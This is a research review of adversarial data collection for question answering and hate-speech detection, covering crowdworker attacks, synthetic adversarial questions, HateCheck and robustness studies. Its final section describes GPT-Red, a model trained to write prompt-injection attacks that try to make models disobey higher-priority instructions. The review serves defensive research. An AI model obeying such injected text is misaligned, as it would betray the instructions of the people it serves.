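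It starts with passages from Wikipedia, either those in SQuAD or new ones. A version of RoBERTa then looks for stretches of text that could serve as answers. For each possible start word *i* and end word *j*, it computes

p(i, j) = σ(s_i · e_j / √d)

where s_i and e_j are lists of *d* numbers that represent the two words as a start and an end, and σ turns the result into a probability. By default, every stretch with a probability above 0.5 becomes a candidate. Scoring starts and ends together lets the program propose overlapping answers, such as "Santa Clara" and "Santa Clara, California", which human question writers often choose.

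In the third step, BART, a text-generation model, writes a question for each candidate answer. The researchers trained it on the adversarial questions plus 10,000 from SQuAD. In samples of 30 questions, 93% were valid, compared with 70% to 77% when BART was trained on adversarial questions alone. The invalid questions usually made sense but did not fit the intended answer.

The last step uses the random-seed effect. Six question-answering models that differ only in their seeds answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, the question stays as it is. Otherwise, if at least two agree on an answer, that becomes the new label, and if no two agree, the program discards the question. This favours questions that models can answer, even though the data is meant to be adversarial, but bad labels were evidently the bigger problem. When RoBERTa was trained on machine-written questions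 alone, this step raised its F1 on the RoBERTa test questions from about 32% to 46%. Training on human-written data still gave a better result, at 54%.

The best results came from training RoBERTa first on 314,811 machine-written questions and then on SQuAD and the human adversarial questions.

### The test against live crowdworkers

They then had crowdworkers question four versions of RoBERTa, assigned at random. A worker earned $0.20 per question and a further $0.50 if the model got it wrong and an expert confirmed the error. Each worker could submit at most 50 questions. The main measure was the verified error rate, calculated for each worker and then averaged across workers so that a few prolific ones would not dominate.

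| Training data | F1 on RoBERTa test questions | Workers | Live questions | Verified error rate, averaged over workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4% | 33 | 705 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and human adversarial questions | 53.1% | 40 | 798 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus machine-written questions on SQuAD passages | 58.0% | 32 | 820 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million on other passages | 57.8% | 30 | 769 | 12.3% |

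Machine-written questions cut the error rate from 17.6% for the best baseline to 8.8%. That is a large effect for data that needed no further human writing, though the generator depended on the original 30,000 questions. Adding another 1.5 million questions did not help. With 30 to 40 workers per model, differences of three or four points could easily be due to chance.

Training on human adversarial questions doubled the F1 on the fixed RoBERTa test set but lowered the live error rate by only three points. A model can evidently improve a great deal on attacks collected earlier while people still fool it almost as often with new ones. Adding machine-written questions then raised F1 by another five points and halved the live error rate.

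Error rates also depend heavily on the rules for collecting questions. In *Beat the AI*, where workers had to beat the model to get a question accepted, they beat a RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD in 44.0% of attempts. In the live trial, where people could submit any question and an expert checked each apparent error, they beat the same kind of model only 20.7% of the time.

Some of the confirmed errors look doubtful. One passage lists Harvard scholars, including "physicists Lisa Randall and Roy Glauber" and the astrophysicist Alyssa Goodman. A worker asked who was in a field closely related to Randall's. The model answered Glauber, which counted as an error because the expected answer was Goodman.

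### Machine suggestions with human editing

Later in 2021, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches. The target was ELECTRA, a stronger model that was also trained on machine-written questions. Its scores on the three *Beat the AI* test sets (77.6%, 71.5% and 63.2% F1) were the best at the time. When people worked alone, only 1.86% of their questions caused a verified model error, or about one error per 81 minutes of work.

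The researchers then gave workers an assistant that suggested questions and answers that they could accept, edit or reject. When the assistant chose suggestions that the target was likely to get wrong, the verified error rate rose to 9.46% and the time per error fell to 11 minutes.

The setting in which workers fooled the target most often did not produce the best training data. A model trained on 2,000 questions from that setting scored 36.2% on the BERT test questions. When the assistant offered the suggestions it rated most probable, workers fooled the target less often (5.63%), but a model trained on their questions scored 40.3%. With questions written without an assistant, the score was 34.2%. Paying people only by the number of errors they find may therefore not produce the most useful data.

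### Adversarial questions and later models

People find large language models harder to stump than earlier models because the newer models know more and are more opaque, according to *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (2024). Still, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's models, which have up to 405 billion parameters, score substantially lower on adversarial question answering than on SQuAD.

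Such a gap is hard to interpret when people also find the adversarial questions harder. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares models with people directly. It estimates the chance of a correct answer as σ(γ(β − θ)), where β is the answerer's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates skilled from unskilled answerers. A question counts as adversarial if a skilled person is more likely than a skilled model to answer it correctly. A dataset's score averages this difference in probability over its questions, with a penalty where human experts disagree and a bonus for questions that separate answerers well.

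Sung and colleagues applied the score to four datasets, one of them their own, using models released up to 2024. Two had scored below zero since 2022, meaning that they were now easier for models than for people. The score for a set of trivia questions written against earlier systems had fallen substantially but was still positive at 0.13. The researchers' own set, by expert trivia writers, scored highest at 0.31.

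Current models still fail some questions that people find easy. In one example from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), models from several companies miscount the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The benchmark repeats its elementary questions and adds close variants, and a model counts as reliable only if it is right every time. One aim is to find out whether models lack an ability or have it but use it inconsistently.

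## Offensive language and hate speech detection

Many people try to get abuse past filters, but few have a reason to trick a question-answering system in ordinary use. Adversarial examples therefore resemble the inputs received after release more closely for abuse classifiers than for question-answering systems. Abuse is harder to label, however, because people disagree about what counts as offensive or hateful.

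### Writing with and without a model to beat

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed the builder and breaker roles from the earlier contests, used crowdworkers as the breakers, and retrained the model after each round. The first target, a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, scored 83.4% F1 on the offensive class. The researchers counted a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat between people who had just met online.

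Workers wrote messages that they considered offensive and earned a point for each one the classifier marked as safe. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries for each, but the points had no cash value. From round two on, both the original classifier and the latest retrained one had to mark a message as safe. The researchers collected 1,000 successful messages in each of three rounds. They also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had the same instructions but did not have to fool a classifier. They added nine safe messages for every offensive one in both sets.

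Workers who wrote the standard messages had no model to beat and mostly wrote crude insults, which the existing classifier could often catch already. The adversarial messages were quite different. Annotators compared 100 standard messages with 100 from the first adversarial round and found profanity in 13% of the standard messages and none of the adversarial ones. Figurative language appeared in 11% of the standard messages and 19% of the adversarial ones, including one with the phrase "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. The share that required knowledge of the world rose from 8% to 14%, and negation was about twice as common in the adversarial messages.

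The table gives F1 on the offensive class for the original classifier and two retrained versions, one trained on all 3,000 standard messages and the other on all 3,000 adversarial messages.

| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained on standard messages | Retrained on adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3% | 82.1% | 78.0% |
| Standard messages | 68.1% | 88.0% | 83.7% |
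| Adversarial, round 1 | 0.0% | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0.0% | 13.7% | 59.9% |

The zeros follow from the collection rule, as in Adversarial NLI. The model in the last column had trained on messages from the same three rounds, so its high scores are a less fair test than results on a round it has not seen. After training on the first adversarial round alone, the classifier scored 32.1% on round three, compared with 13.7% for the model trained on three times as many standard messages. The adversarial messages were therefore more useful against later attacks, although 32.1% is still a poor score. They also lowered the final model's score on Wikipedia comments by about five points.

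Workers' results are consistent with this. Their average score, out of five points, fell from 4.56 in round one to 2.56 in round two and 1.6 in round three. In round three, the original classifier marked 83% of their messages as safe, while the retrained one marked only 19% as safe. But no worker tried to fool a classifier retrained on standard messages, so the live results don't measure how much standard messages would have helped.

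The researchers then showed workers part of a friendly conversation and asked for an offensive reply. This made the final classifier easier to fool, and the average score went back up to 2.89. When one speaker said they loved to read, a worker replied that "reading the menu" doesn't count, which is an insult only in context. A new BERT classifier trained on such replies scored 66.4% F1 when given the conversation and 59.0% when given only the reply. Later work on chat models faced the same problem, since an attack can span several turns.

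### Four rounds of hate speech

Hate speech is narrower than offensive language, and researchers have trouble finding enough examples of it. They often search social media for slurs and other keywords, which fills the dataset with the most obvious cases. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, had people write the examples instead. Over four rounds, 20 trained annotators, supervised by two specialists in online hate, produced 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful. The annotators earned £16 an hour, so their pay did not depend on fooling the model.

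The target in every round was a RoBERTa classifier. The researchers trained the first version on 11 existing datasets with 468,928 entries in total. After each round, they added the new data and trained another version.

| Round | How annotators found examples | Entries | Share hateful | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own invention | 11,157 | 65% | 54.7% |
| 2 | Suggested weaknesses; half are contrast examples | 9,996 | 50% | 34.3% |
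| 3 | Real hateful posts as inspiration; half are contrast examples | 9,950 | 50% | 27.8% |
| 4 | As in round 3, with an assigned target group | 10,152 | 50% | 27.7% |
| All | | 41,255 | 54% | 36.6% |

In round one, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the model. For round two, Vidgen and colleagues listed 22 model weaknesses known from earlier research. Ten were ways of expressing hate that models tend to miss, such as rhetorical questions, misspellings and attacks phrased in positive words. The other twelve were kinds of harmless text that models tend to flag, such as a complaint about a black cat or a reply that quotes hate speech to condemn it.

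The other half of round two consisted of contrast examples, texts changed just enough to flip the correct label. An annotator could make a hateful sentence harmless by adding "not", praising the group instead, or replacing "black people" with "the local council". A model that relies on individual words will get one of the two versions wrong. Annotators wrote the altered versions without seeing the model's response, and another annotator checked each one.

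In round three, annotators looked at real hateful posts for inspiration but had to change the text substantially before submitting it. In round four, each annotator was also assigned a group to focus on, such as Muslims or women. They read forums hostile to that group and looked for harmless discussions of it that a model might misjudge.

### Labels, templates and the habits of a few writers

From round two on, each hateful entry has labels for its type and target. The five types are derogation (open insults), animosity (implied or subtle abuse), threats, dehumanization, and support for hateful people, events or organizations. For targets, annotators worked from a list of 29 groups and some combinations, such as Muslim women. The type labels show that the model missed only 18.2% of threats but 46.4% of animosity, and that the dataset contains very uneven amounts of the five types.

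Annotators agreed less as the entries became more realistic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement was 0.82 in round two, 0.55 in round three and 0.52 in round four. It fell partly because animosity made up a growing share of the entries, and people disagree more about implied abuse than about open insults.

After round two, the researchers banned templates, which are sentences reused with only the name of the group changed. Annotators had used them to cover many groups quickly and to exploit a weakness repeatedly once they had found it. A model trained on many copies of a sentence can learn that sentence and little else.

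In round two, scores were high when the same annotators had written the training and test entries, but fell substantially on entries from annotators whose work was not in the training data. The model had evidently learned some of the annotators' habits. The gap was small in Adversarial NLI, which had a larger pool of crowdworkers. Vidgen and colleagues had only ten annotators at that stage, because training them and looking after their welfare is expensive. From then on, they made sure about half of each test set came from people who had written none of the training data.

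### Did the later models improve?

The model error rate fell by about half, from 54.7% to 27.7%. About three quarters of the drop came between the first two rounds, and the rate barely changed between the last two. Vidgen and colleagues think the figures understate the improvement, since annotators got better at fooling the model as they gained experience. That is plausible, but the task also changed in every round and ten new annotators joined for the last four weeks, so the error rates don't isolate the effect of retraining.

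Test scores allow a better comparison, and the table gives them as macro F1 for the four target models. Unlike Dinan and colleagues, the researchers kept entries that had not fooled the model, so no score is zero by design.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Round 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.8% | 54.4% | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| plus round 1 | 90.2% | 66.1% | 62.9% | 60.9% |
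| plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4% | 77.1% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| plus rounds 1, 2 and 3 | 92.0% | 78.0% | 75.9% | 76.0% |

Adding round one to the training data did not improve the model's score on round four. Adding round two raised it by 14 points, even though the round-four entries were written later. In Adversarial NLI, training on one round had raised BERT's score on the next by only about four points. The obvious possible explanations for the larger gain are round two's list of weaknesses and its contrast examples. But contrast examples also make up half of every later test set, so part of the gain may come from the model learning their format. Vidgen and colleagues left the separate effects of original entries and contrast examples to future work.

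### What HateCheck tests

They also needed a test from outside the project and used *HateCheck*, which Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed to find specific weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. It consists of 3,728 short texts divided into 29 tests, each for one skill. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs, or insults with misspelled words. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them. For example, "No immigrant deserves to die" uses the language of a threat to say the opposite, and "You have to stop calling immigrants disgusting" repeats an insult to object to it.

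To choose the tests, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees complained that moderation systems removed posts by people calling out abuse. The researchers left out humour and other cases where people disagree about the right answer. Five annotators then checked every text, and the researchers kept a text only if at least four agreed with its intended label.

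Most of the texts come from templates, which Vidgen and colleagues banned. Templates are more useful in a test than in training data, because putting seven different groups into the same sentences shows whether a model protects them equally. One BERT classifier correctly labeled 35% of these texts about women and roughly 70% of those about each of the other groups.

Perspective, a commercial moderation tool from Google, did best of the systems that Röttger and colleagues tested, scoring 76.6% overall. It caught 89.5% of the hateful texts but got only 48.2% of the harmless ones right. On harmless sentences that negate a hateful statement, such as the one saying immigrants don't deserve to die, it scored 3.8%. The overall figure is less impressive than it looks, because about 69% of the HateCheck texts are hateful and a program that labelled everything hateful would score that much.

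Vidgen and colleagues' first target model scored 60% on HateCheck, worse than that trivial program. Their last model scored 95% and did almost equally well on hateful and harmless texts.

Vidgen and colleagues doubted that HateCheck was fully independent of their data. The weaknesses they suggested to annotators in round two are largely those that HateCheck tests, including negation, quoted hate, spaced-out letters and insults aimed at objects. They found 21 matches between the two datasets after ignoring capitals and punctuation, or 0.05% of their entries, but texts can be very similar without matching exactly. Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem also worked on both projects.

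Still, the overlap can't account for most of the gain. After round one, before annotators had seen the list of weaknesses, the retrained model already classified 91% of the hateful texts and 67% of the harmless ones correctly, or about 84% overall. The list and the contrast examples may explain much of the rise from there to 95%, especially on harmless texts. Röttger and colleagues also caution, and Vidgen and colleagues repeat, that a good score shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses, not that it will recognise hate in general.

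### Helping annotators find examples

Inventing thousands of original attacks is slow, and people run out of ideas. In *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*, Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) therefore tried several ways of helping annotators while building GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples. Seven annotators worked 30 hours each, and two more joined for the last round. The target was a German language model trained on existing hate-speech datasets.

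In round one, annotators worked without help. In round two, the researchers machine-translated the English entries from Vidgen and colleagues and kept those where the target model disagreed with the original label. Annotators only had to check whether the translation made sense and the label still held in a German-speaking country, which produced 3,996 examples. In round three, the researchers ran the model over a million sentences from German newspapers, assuming that published news rarely contains hate speech. The model flagged 8,056 sentences. Annotators checked 3,227 of them, starting with those the model was most sure about, and almost all were false alarms. In round four, annotators wrote contrast examples for entries the model had got wrong or was unsure about.

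Training on all four rounds raised the model's macro F1 on the GAHD test set from 62.3% to 82.2%. That gain is partly inflated, since most examples from rounds two and three were included only because an earlier version of the model got them wrong. The German part of *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends HateCheck to ten more languages, is a better test, and accuracy there rose from 76.8% to 89.0%. Performance dropped slightly on ordinary web posts.

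Goldzycher and colleagues compared the methods by adding 800 examples from one round at a time to the original training data and averaging the results over ten random seeds.

| Source of the 800 examples | Share of hateful texts in the source | Change in accuracy on German HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, unaided writing | 46% | +2.8 points |
| Round 2, mostly translations | 74% | +1.2 points |
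| Round 3, newspaper sentences | 1.5% | −2.1 points |
| Round 4, mostly contrast examples | 39% | +1.3 points |
| All four rounds mixed | 42% | +9.8 points |

The mixture did far better than any single method and gave most of the gain that the full training set of 7,701 examples gave. The methods seem to correct different mistakes. Translations mainly helped the model catch hate it had missed, while the other rounds mainly stopped it from flagging harmless text. An even balance of hateful and harmless texts can't fully explain the mixture's advantage, since round one had nearly the same balance.

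Contrast examples alone raised accuracy on negated hate from 24% to 79% but lowered accuracy on direct threats from 94% to 56%. More of these examples were harmless than hateful, and the model apparently learned to label too little text as hateful. With the full dataset, accuracy on direct threats stayed at 94%.

### Newer models, the same mistakes

Goldzycher and colleagues also tested general-purpose language models on GAHD. GPT-4 scored 83.3% with five examples in its prompt, about the same as the much smaller German model trained on GAHD. Every language model they tried misclassified the same thirty texts, with and without examples in the prompt. All thirty were harmless, and many condemned hate or reported hate crimes. GAHD is still not trivial, at least for smaller models, since the open model Qwen2.5-14B scores between 69% and 78% in *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language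 Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), depending on how it was trained.

The same errors appear in other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted HateCheck to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with help from native speakers and local experts. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did best, with F1 scores between 80% and 89%. Across the models tested without further training, accuracy was lowest on texts that quote or mention hate in order to reject it, and it was also low on negated hate. Both were among Perspective's worst results in 2020. Models have improved a great deal, but they still sometimes classify a text as hateful because it contains hateful words, even when its message is not hateful.

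*HateBench* (2025) reports that programs can evade many hate speech detectors by editing a hateful text until it passes, though most of these programs need more than 100 attempts per text. A replication, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), concludes that newer models alone have not removed the threat.

### From test sets to real posts

The model of Vidgen and colleagues rose from 60% to 95% on HateCheck, but its later versions were no better than the first at recognising hate in ordinary Reddit posts. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested the models from all four rounds on posts written between 2017 and 2022. Macro F1, averaged over the years, was 59.8% for the round-one model, 55.3% and 56.4% for the next two, and 59.2% for the round-four model. GPT-4o scored 70.8%. The later models also did no better when the researchers replaced a word in each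 sentence with a newly coined one of the same meaning. The round-one model changed its answer 3.5% of the time and the round-four model 6.5%.

Detection is difficult partly because language changes. "Gammon", for instance, used to mean only ham but became a political insult in Britain. Across 20 models, a high rank on HateCheck did not predict a high rank on the Reddit posts. The estimated correlation was −0.27, but with so few models it could easily be zero. The Reddit results show that a large gain on a test of known weaknesses can bring no visible gain elsewhere, but they come from one collection of 3,000 posts and don't show that adversarial training is useless.

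Hate speech is also much rarer in real posts than in adversarial datasets. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent one day on Twitter in eight languages. On average, 0.29% were hateful, compared with 54% of the entries written for Vidgen and colleagues' dataset.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful tweets and 95% of all others. Out of 100,000 tweets, 290 would be hateful, and the classifier would catch about 276 of them. It would also flag about 4,986 of the other 99,710, so only about one in 19 flagged tweets would be hateful. False alarms would overwhelm a moderation system that used this classifier, even though its 5% error rate looks small on a balanced test set.

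Tonneau and colleagues found that no classifier they tested caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the most recent model they tested, caught a large share of them but with very low precision. Many false alarms were rude tweets that attacked no protected group, and some quoted or mentioned hate without endorsing it. The classifiers were more useful for ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human moderators could find much of the hate by reading those first.

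## Whether training on adversarial examples makes models more robust in general

Hate-speech classifiers trained on adversarial examples improved greatly on HateCheck but not on ordinary Reddit posts. Training on people's attacks may make a model better at the whole task, or only at handling similar attacks. To tell which, researchers need a second model trained on the same amount of standard data, and an out-of-domain test, which uses data from a different source than the training data. Few early studies had both.

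### A randomized comparison

Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to write questions while trying to fool BERT, while trying to fool ELECTRA, or with no model present. All worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and earned $0.75 for five questions about a passage. Workers with a model to fool also earned $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. Because the assignment was random, systematic differences between the questions must come from the model and the bonus, not from differences between people who like attacking models and people who don't. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

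The researchers then built three training sets for each target model. If two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, for example, those two went into the "fooled" set. For the "random" set, the researchers picked two of the same five questions at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT. For the "standard" set, they picked two questions about that passage from the workers who had no model. They skipped passages where nobody had fooled the target. The three BERT sets therefore cover the same passages and contain 11,330 questions each.

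The random set includes failed attempts to fool a model as well as successful ones. Comparing it with the standard set therefore shows the effect of trying to fool a model, and comparing it with the fooled set shows the effect of keeping only the successes.

One weakness of the design is that the fooled set probably contains more bad labels than the other two, since a worker's mistake can be counted as the model's. Workers earned a bonus for any wrong prediction, and other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. In Adversarial NLI, writers earned a bonus only for errors that other people had confirmed.

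### Better on adversarial tests, worse on outside ones

Kaushik and colleagues trained each model ten times on each set and averaged the results. They tested the models on the questions from *Beat the AI* and on 12 outside datasets from a 2019 contest, which include biomedical questions, news, trivia and school textbooks. The table gives exact-match scores for models trained on the BERT sets, with scores on the outside datasets averaged across all 12.

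| Model | Test | Fooled | Random | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Questions written against RoBERTa | 11.0% | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| BERT | 12 outside datasets | 23.4% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| RoBERTa | Questions written against RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| RoBERTa | 12 outside datasets | 38.0% | 42.6% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, with 23,100 older questions added | Questions written against RoBERTa | 25.2% | 24.6% | 16.1% |
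| RoBERTa, with 23,100 older questions added | 12 outside datasets | 42.2% | 47.0% | 47.7% |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled a model, instead of standard questions, raised its exact-match score by 9.1 points on questions written against RoBERTa, 10.2 on those written against BERT and 6.3 on those written against BiDAF. On the outside datasets, training on standard questions worked better. BERT did significantly better with this training on nine of the 12 datasets. On biomedical questions, for example, it scored 35.1% after standard training and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled a model.

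Most of the loss came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. BERT's average on the outside datasets was 9.8 points lower after training on these questions than after training on standard ones, and 6.7 points lower than after training on the random set, which included failed attempts. Bad labels may explain part of this loss. The random set also helped about as much as the fooled set on the adversarial tests, so there was little reason to discard the failed attempts. Nie and colleagues had found model errors far more useful than other examples, but they had verified the labels of those errors and tested on the same kind of data they trained on.

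The clearest exception among the outside datasets was DROP, which contains many questions about numbers. RoBERTa scored 24.4% on it after standard training, 34.1% after training on questions that had fooled a model, and 38.1% after training on random ones. But the people who wrote DROP's questions could submit only those that a model got wrong, so DROP is another adversarial test.

Adding the 23,100 older questions, which had been used to train the original target models, almost closed the gap between the random and standard sets for RoBERTa. But RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the outside datasets when trained on the older questions alone, and adding the fooled questions lowered that average by more than four points.

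*Beat the AI* reported more encouraging results for mixtures, but it measured ordinary performance on SQuAD, which was also in the training data. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reported a better result on outside data, where adding machine-written questions to SQuAD and the human adversarial questions improved performance on nine of the 12 contest datasets. That training set was far larger, and the program had filtered out many bad labels, so the result doesn't contradict the randomized study.

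### How the bonus changed the questions

The workers' incentives help explain the losses. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in three validation sets of 1,130 questions each.

| First word | Standard | Random | Fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 416 | 492 | 587 |
| Who | 220 | 182 | 159 |
| When | 148 | 103 | 50 |

BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who noticed this had a reason to ask about something else. That would explain the drop from 148 "when" questions to 103. The further drop to 50 came from removing the questions BERT had answered correctly. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model few examples involving dates, although people often ask about them.

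Questions that needed numerical reasoning became more common, with 7 in a sample of 100 standard questions, 18 in the random sample and 11 in the sample of questions that fooled the model. This fits the results on DROP. The effect depended on the target model, as the samples collected against ELECTRA showed no such increase. Kaushik and colleagues suggested asking workers to edit existing questions rather than write new ones, which would keep the mix of topics closer to the original.

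### The objection that adversarial collection narrows the data

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, had objected to adversarial collection for benchmarks on similar grounds. They argued that if a test keeps only the examples that one model fails, it can leave out whole skills that the task requires, because that model already has them. They called this "mode-seeking", because the examples concentrate on the model's weak points instead of covering the task. For example, if the first model could read dates, the test might have hardly any questions about them, and a new model that could not read dates would lose few points.

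Bowman and Dahl also saw a bad incentive in tests that contain only the target model's mistakes, because a developer can get a high score with a model that makes just as many mistakes in different places. They preferred ordinary tests with harder examples, more careful labelling and enough items to detect small differences. They accepted, as a supplement, adversarial competitions in which people attack several systems and compare how hard each one is to fool.

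The objection is strong for a test built from one model's failures but weaker for training data, because developers can keep ordinary examples in the training set. Repeating the collection might also help. If a retrained model became worse at dates, the next group of writers could exploit that, and their questions about dates would go back into the data. This can't happen in a single round, like the one Kaushik and colleagues ran.

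### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection for natural language inference. To make this affordable, they used only ten premises, all paragraphs from Project Gutenberg, a free e-book library, on topics including sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. They also reduced the three labels to two, entailed and not entailed, because people often disagree about whether a statement is neutral or a contradiction.

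The study compared three ways of collecting hypotheses, each with different crowdworkers. Some workers wrote with no model, some against a fixed RoBERTa model, and some against the same model retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses, 550 per round. Workers earned a bonus for fooling the model only if other people confirmed the label. About 7,000 hypotheses per method passed the checks, which required three checkers to agree or, failing that, four out of five.

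For the final test, three of the researchers and five other specialists wrote 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages, without a model to fool. One false hypothesis was that a piano makes sound because its keys vibrate. The researchers removed 21 hypotheses for which too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. People scored 93.2% on the rest.

Standard data gave the best results over the first four rounds, but its accuracy then levelled off while accuracy with adversarial data kept rising. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% with data from the retrained-model method and made 26% fewer errors than with standard data, which implies that it scored about 79% with standard data. The fixed-model method scored between the two, and its differences from both were statistically significant. Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues still judged them better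 value because more standard data was no longer helping much.

The table compares the three datasets. The last four rows use samples of equal size.

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ALBERT, a newer model, on the expert test | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |
| Similarity of each example to its nearest match (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Distinct two-word sequences | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
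| Mean length of hypothesis, in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a model that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

ALBERT also did best with data from the retrained-model method, even though nobody had written the examples against ALBERT. It gained only 2.7 points over training on standard data, about half of RoBERTa's gain, so part of the benefit was specific to the model the examples were written against.

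Wallace and colleagues presented the variety of their data as evidence against Bowman and Dahl's concern about narrowing. The similarity scores support them when the target is retrained, but examples written against a fixed target were slightly more alike than those written with no model, so the concern seems justified in that case. The count of two-word sequences is weaker evidence of variety than it looks, because the hypotheses in the retrained-model data were 20% longer but contained only 10% more distinct sequences.

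### What ten passages can show

By the end, each model had trained on nearly 700 hypotheses about every passage in the test. A model could therefore do well on the test by learning those ten passages thoroughly, without getting better at inference on other texts. Wallace and colleagues checked for this using the misleading sentence pairs of McCoy and colleagues and part of MultiNLI. None of the three methods had made RoBERTa noticeably better at inference in general. The models from all three methods scored about the same as each other and as the original model, which had none of the new data.

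Wallace and colleagues intended the ten passages as a small-scale version of a much larger project. They reasoned that if many rounds of adversarial writing can cover everything one could ask about ten passages, the same method applied to many more passages might cover inference in general. That is plausible but expensive. Collecting 690 verified hypotheses for each of the 10,000 passages in the question-answering study would produce 6.9 million examples and cost about $7 million at Adversarial NLI's cost per example. Far fewer examples would be enough if what a model learns from one passage carried over to others, but the results on outside tests showed no evidence of that.

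### Programs that imitate human attackers

Programs can write some of the additional adversarial examples that people can't supply. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on imitations of past human attacks protects a model against later ones. They trained T5, a text-generation model, on the first round of Adversarial NLI to produce the hypothesis a crowdworker had written for a given premise and label. In a second version, a small classifier adjusted T5 at each word to make the hypothesis fit its label.

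The researchers added the generated examples to the training data of a BERT model already trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the human examples from round one. They compared this with TextFooler, a program that replaces important words with near-synonyms.

| Generated examples added | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
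| Imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Imitation guided by a classifier | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Training on generated imitations of adversarial examples raised BERT's accuracy from chance to about 40% on later rounds that neither BERT nor the generator had seen. This gain is surprisingly large, because a similar BERT model reached only 33.4% on round three when Nie and colleagues added the real round-two examples to its training data.

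TextFooler's examples fooled the original BERT model 96% of the time, compared with 76% to 78% for the imitations, counting only examples with correct labels, but they were much worse for training. Label quality did not predict usefulness either. In samples of 100, 39% of the plain imitations had the right label, compared with 51% of TextFooler's examples and 78% of the guided imitations.

It is odd that a mostly mislabelled dataset improved natural language inference. Perhaps the generator copied the crowdworkers' habits, including the cues that let a model score above 40% on Adversarial NLI without seeing the premises. BERT may have learned some of those cues from the generated examples.

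In a second experiment on the hate-speech data of Vidgen and colleagues, the gains on later rounds were too small to distinguish from chance. Sinha and colleagues found that imitation lowered accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI and needed about 1,000 human examples to work well. Nobody wrote new attacks against the improved models, so the results show protection only against attacks that people had aimed at other models.

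### Adversarial training of large models

Large language models already have broad abilities before developers train them on attacks, so the main concern is whether this training teaches them to resist new kinds of attack. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) argues that existing attack sets are too small to do so, because models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. The paper has the same first author as the 20-round study and deals mainly with prompt injection, where text in a web page, an email or a user's message tries to make a model disobey higher-priority instructions.

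GPT-Red is a model trained to write attacks in place of paid people. It earned a reward when an attack worked, while the defending models earned one for resisting and finishing their original task. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which is the narrowing Bowman and Dahl worried about. Using several defenders with different weaknesses reduced this narrowing, and the attacker learned to look for the weakness of each.

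The team also ran a controlled experiment with a smaller model, comparing an attacker that kept learning with one that stayed fixed. Defenders became more robust on held-out tests when the attacker kept learning, much as retraining the target had helped in the experiment with ten passages.

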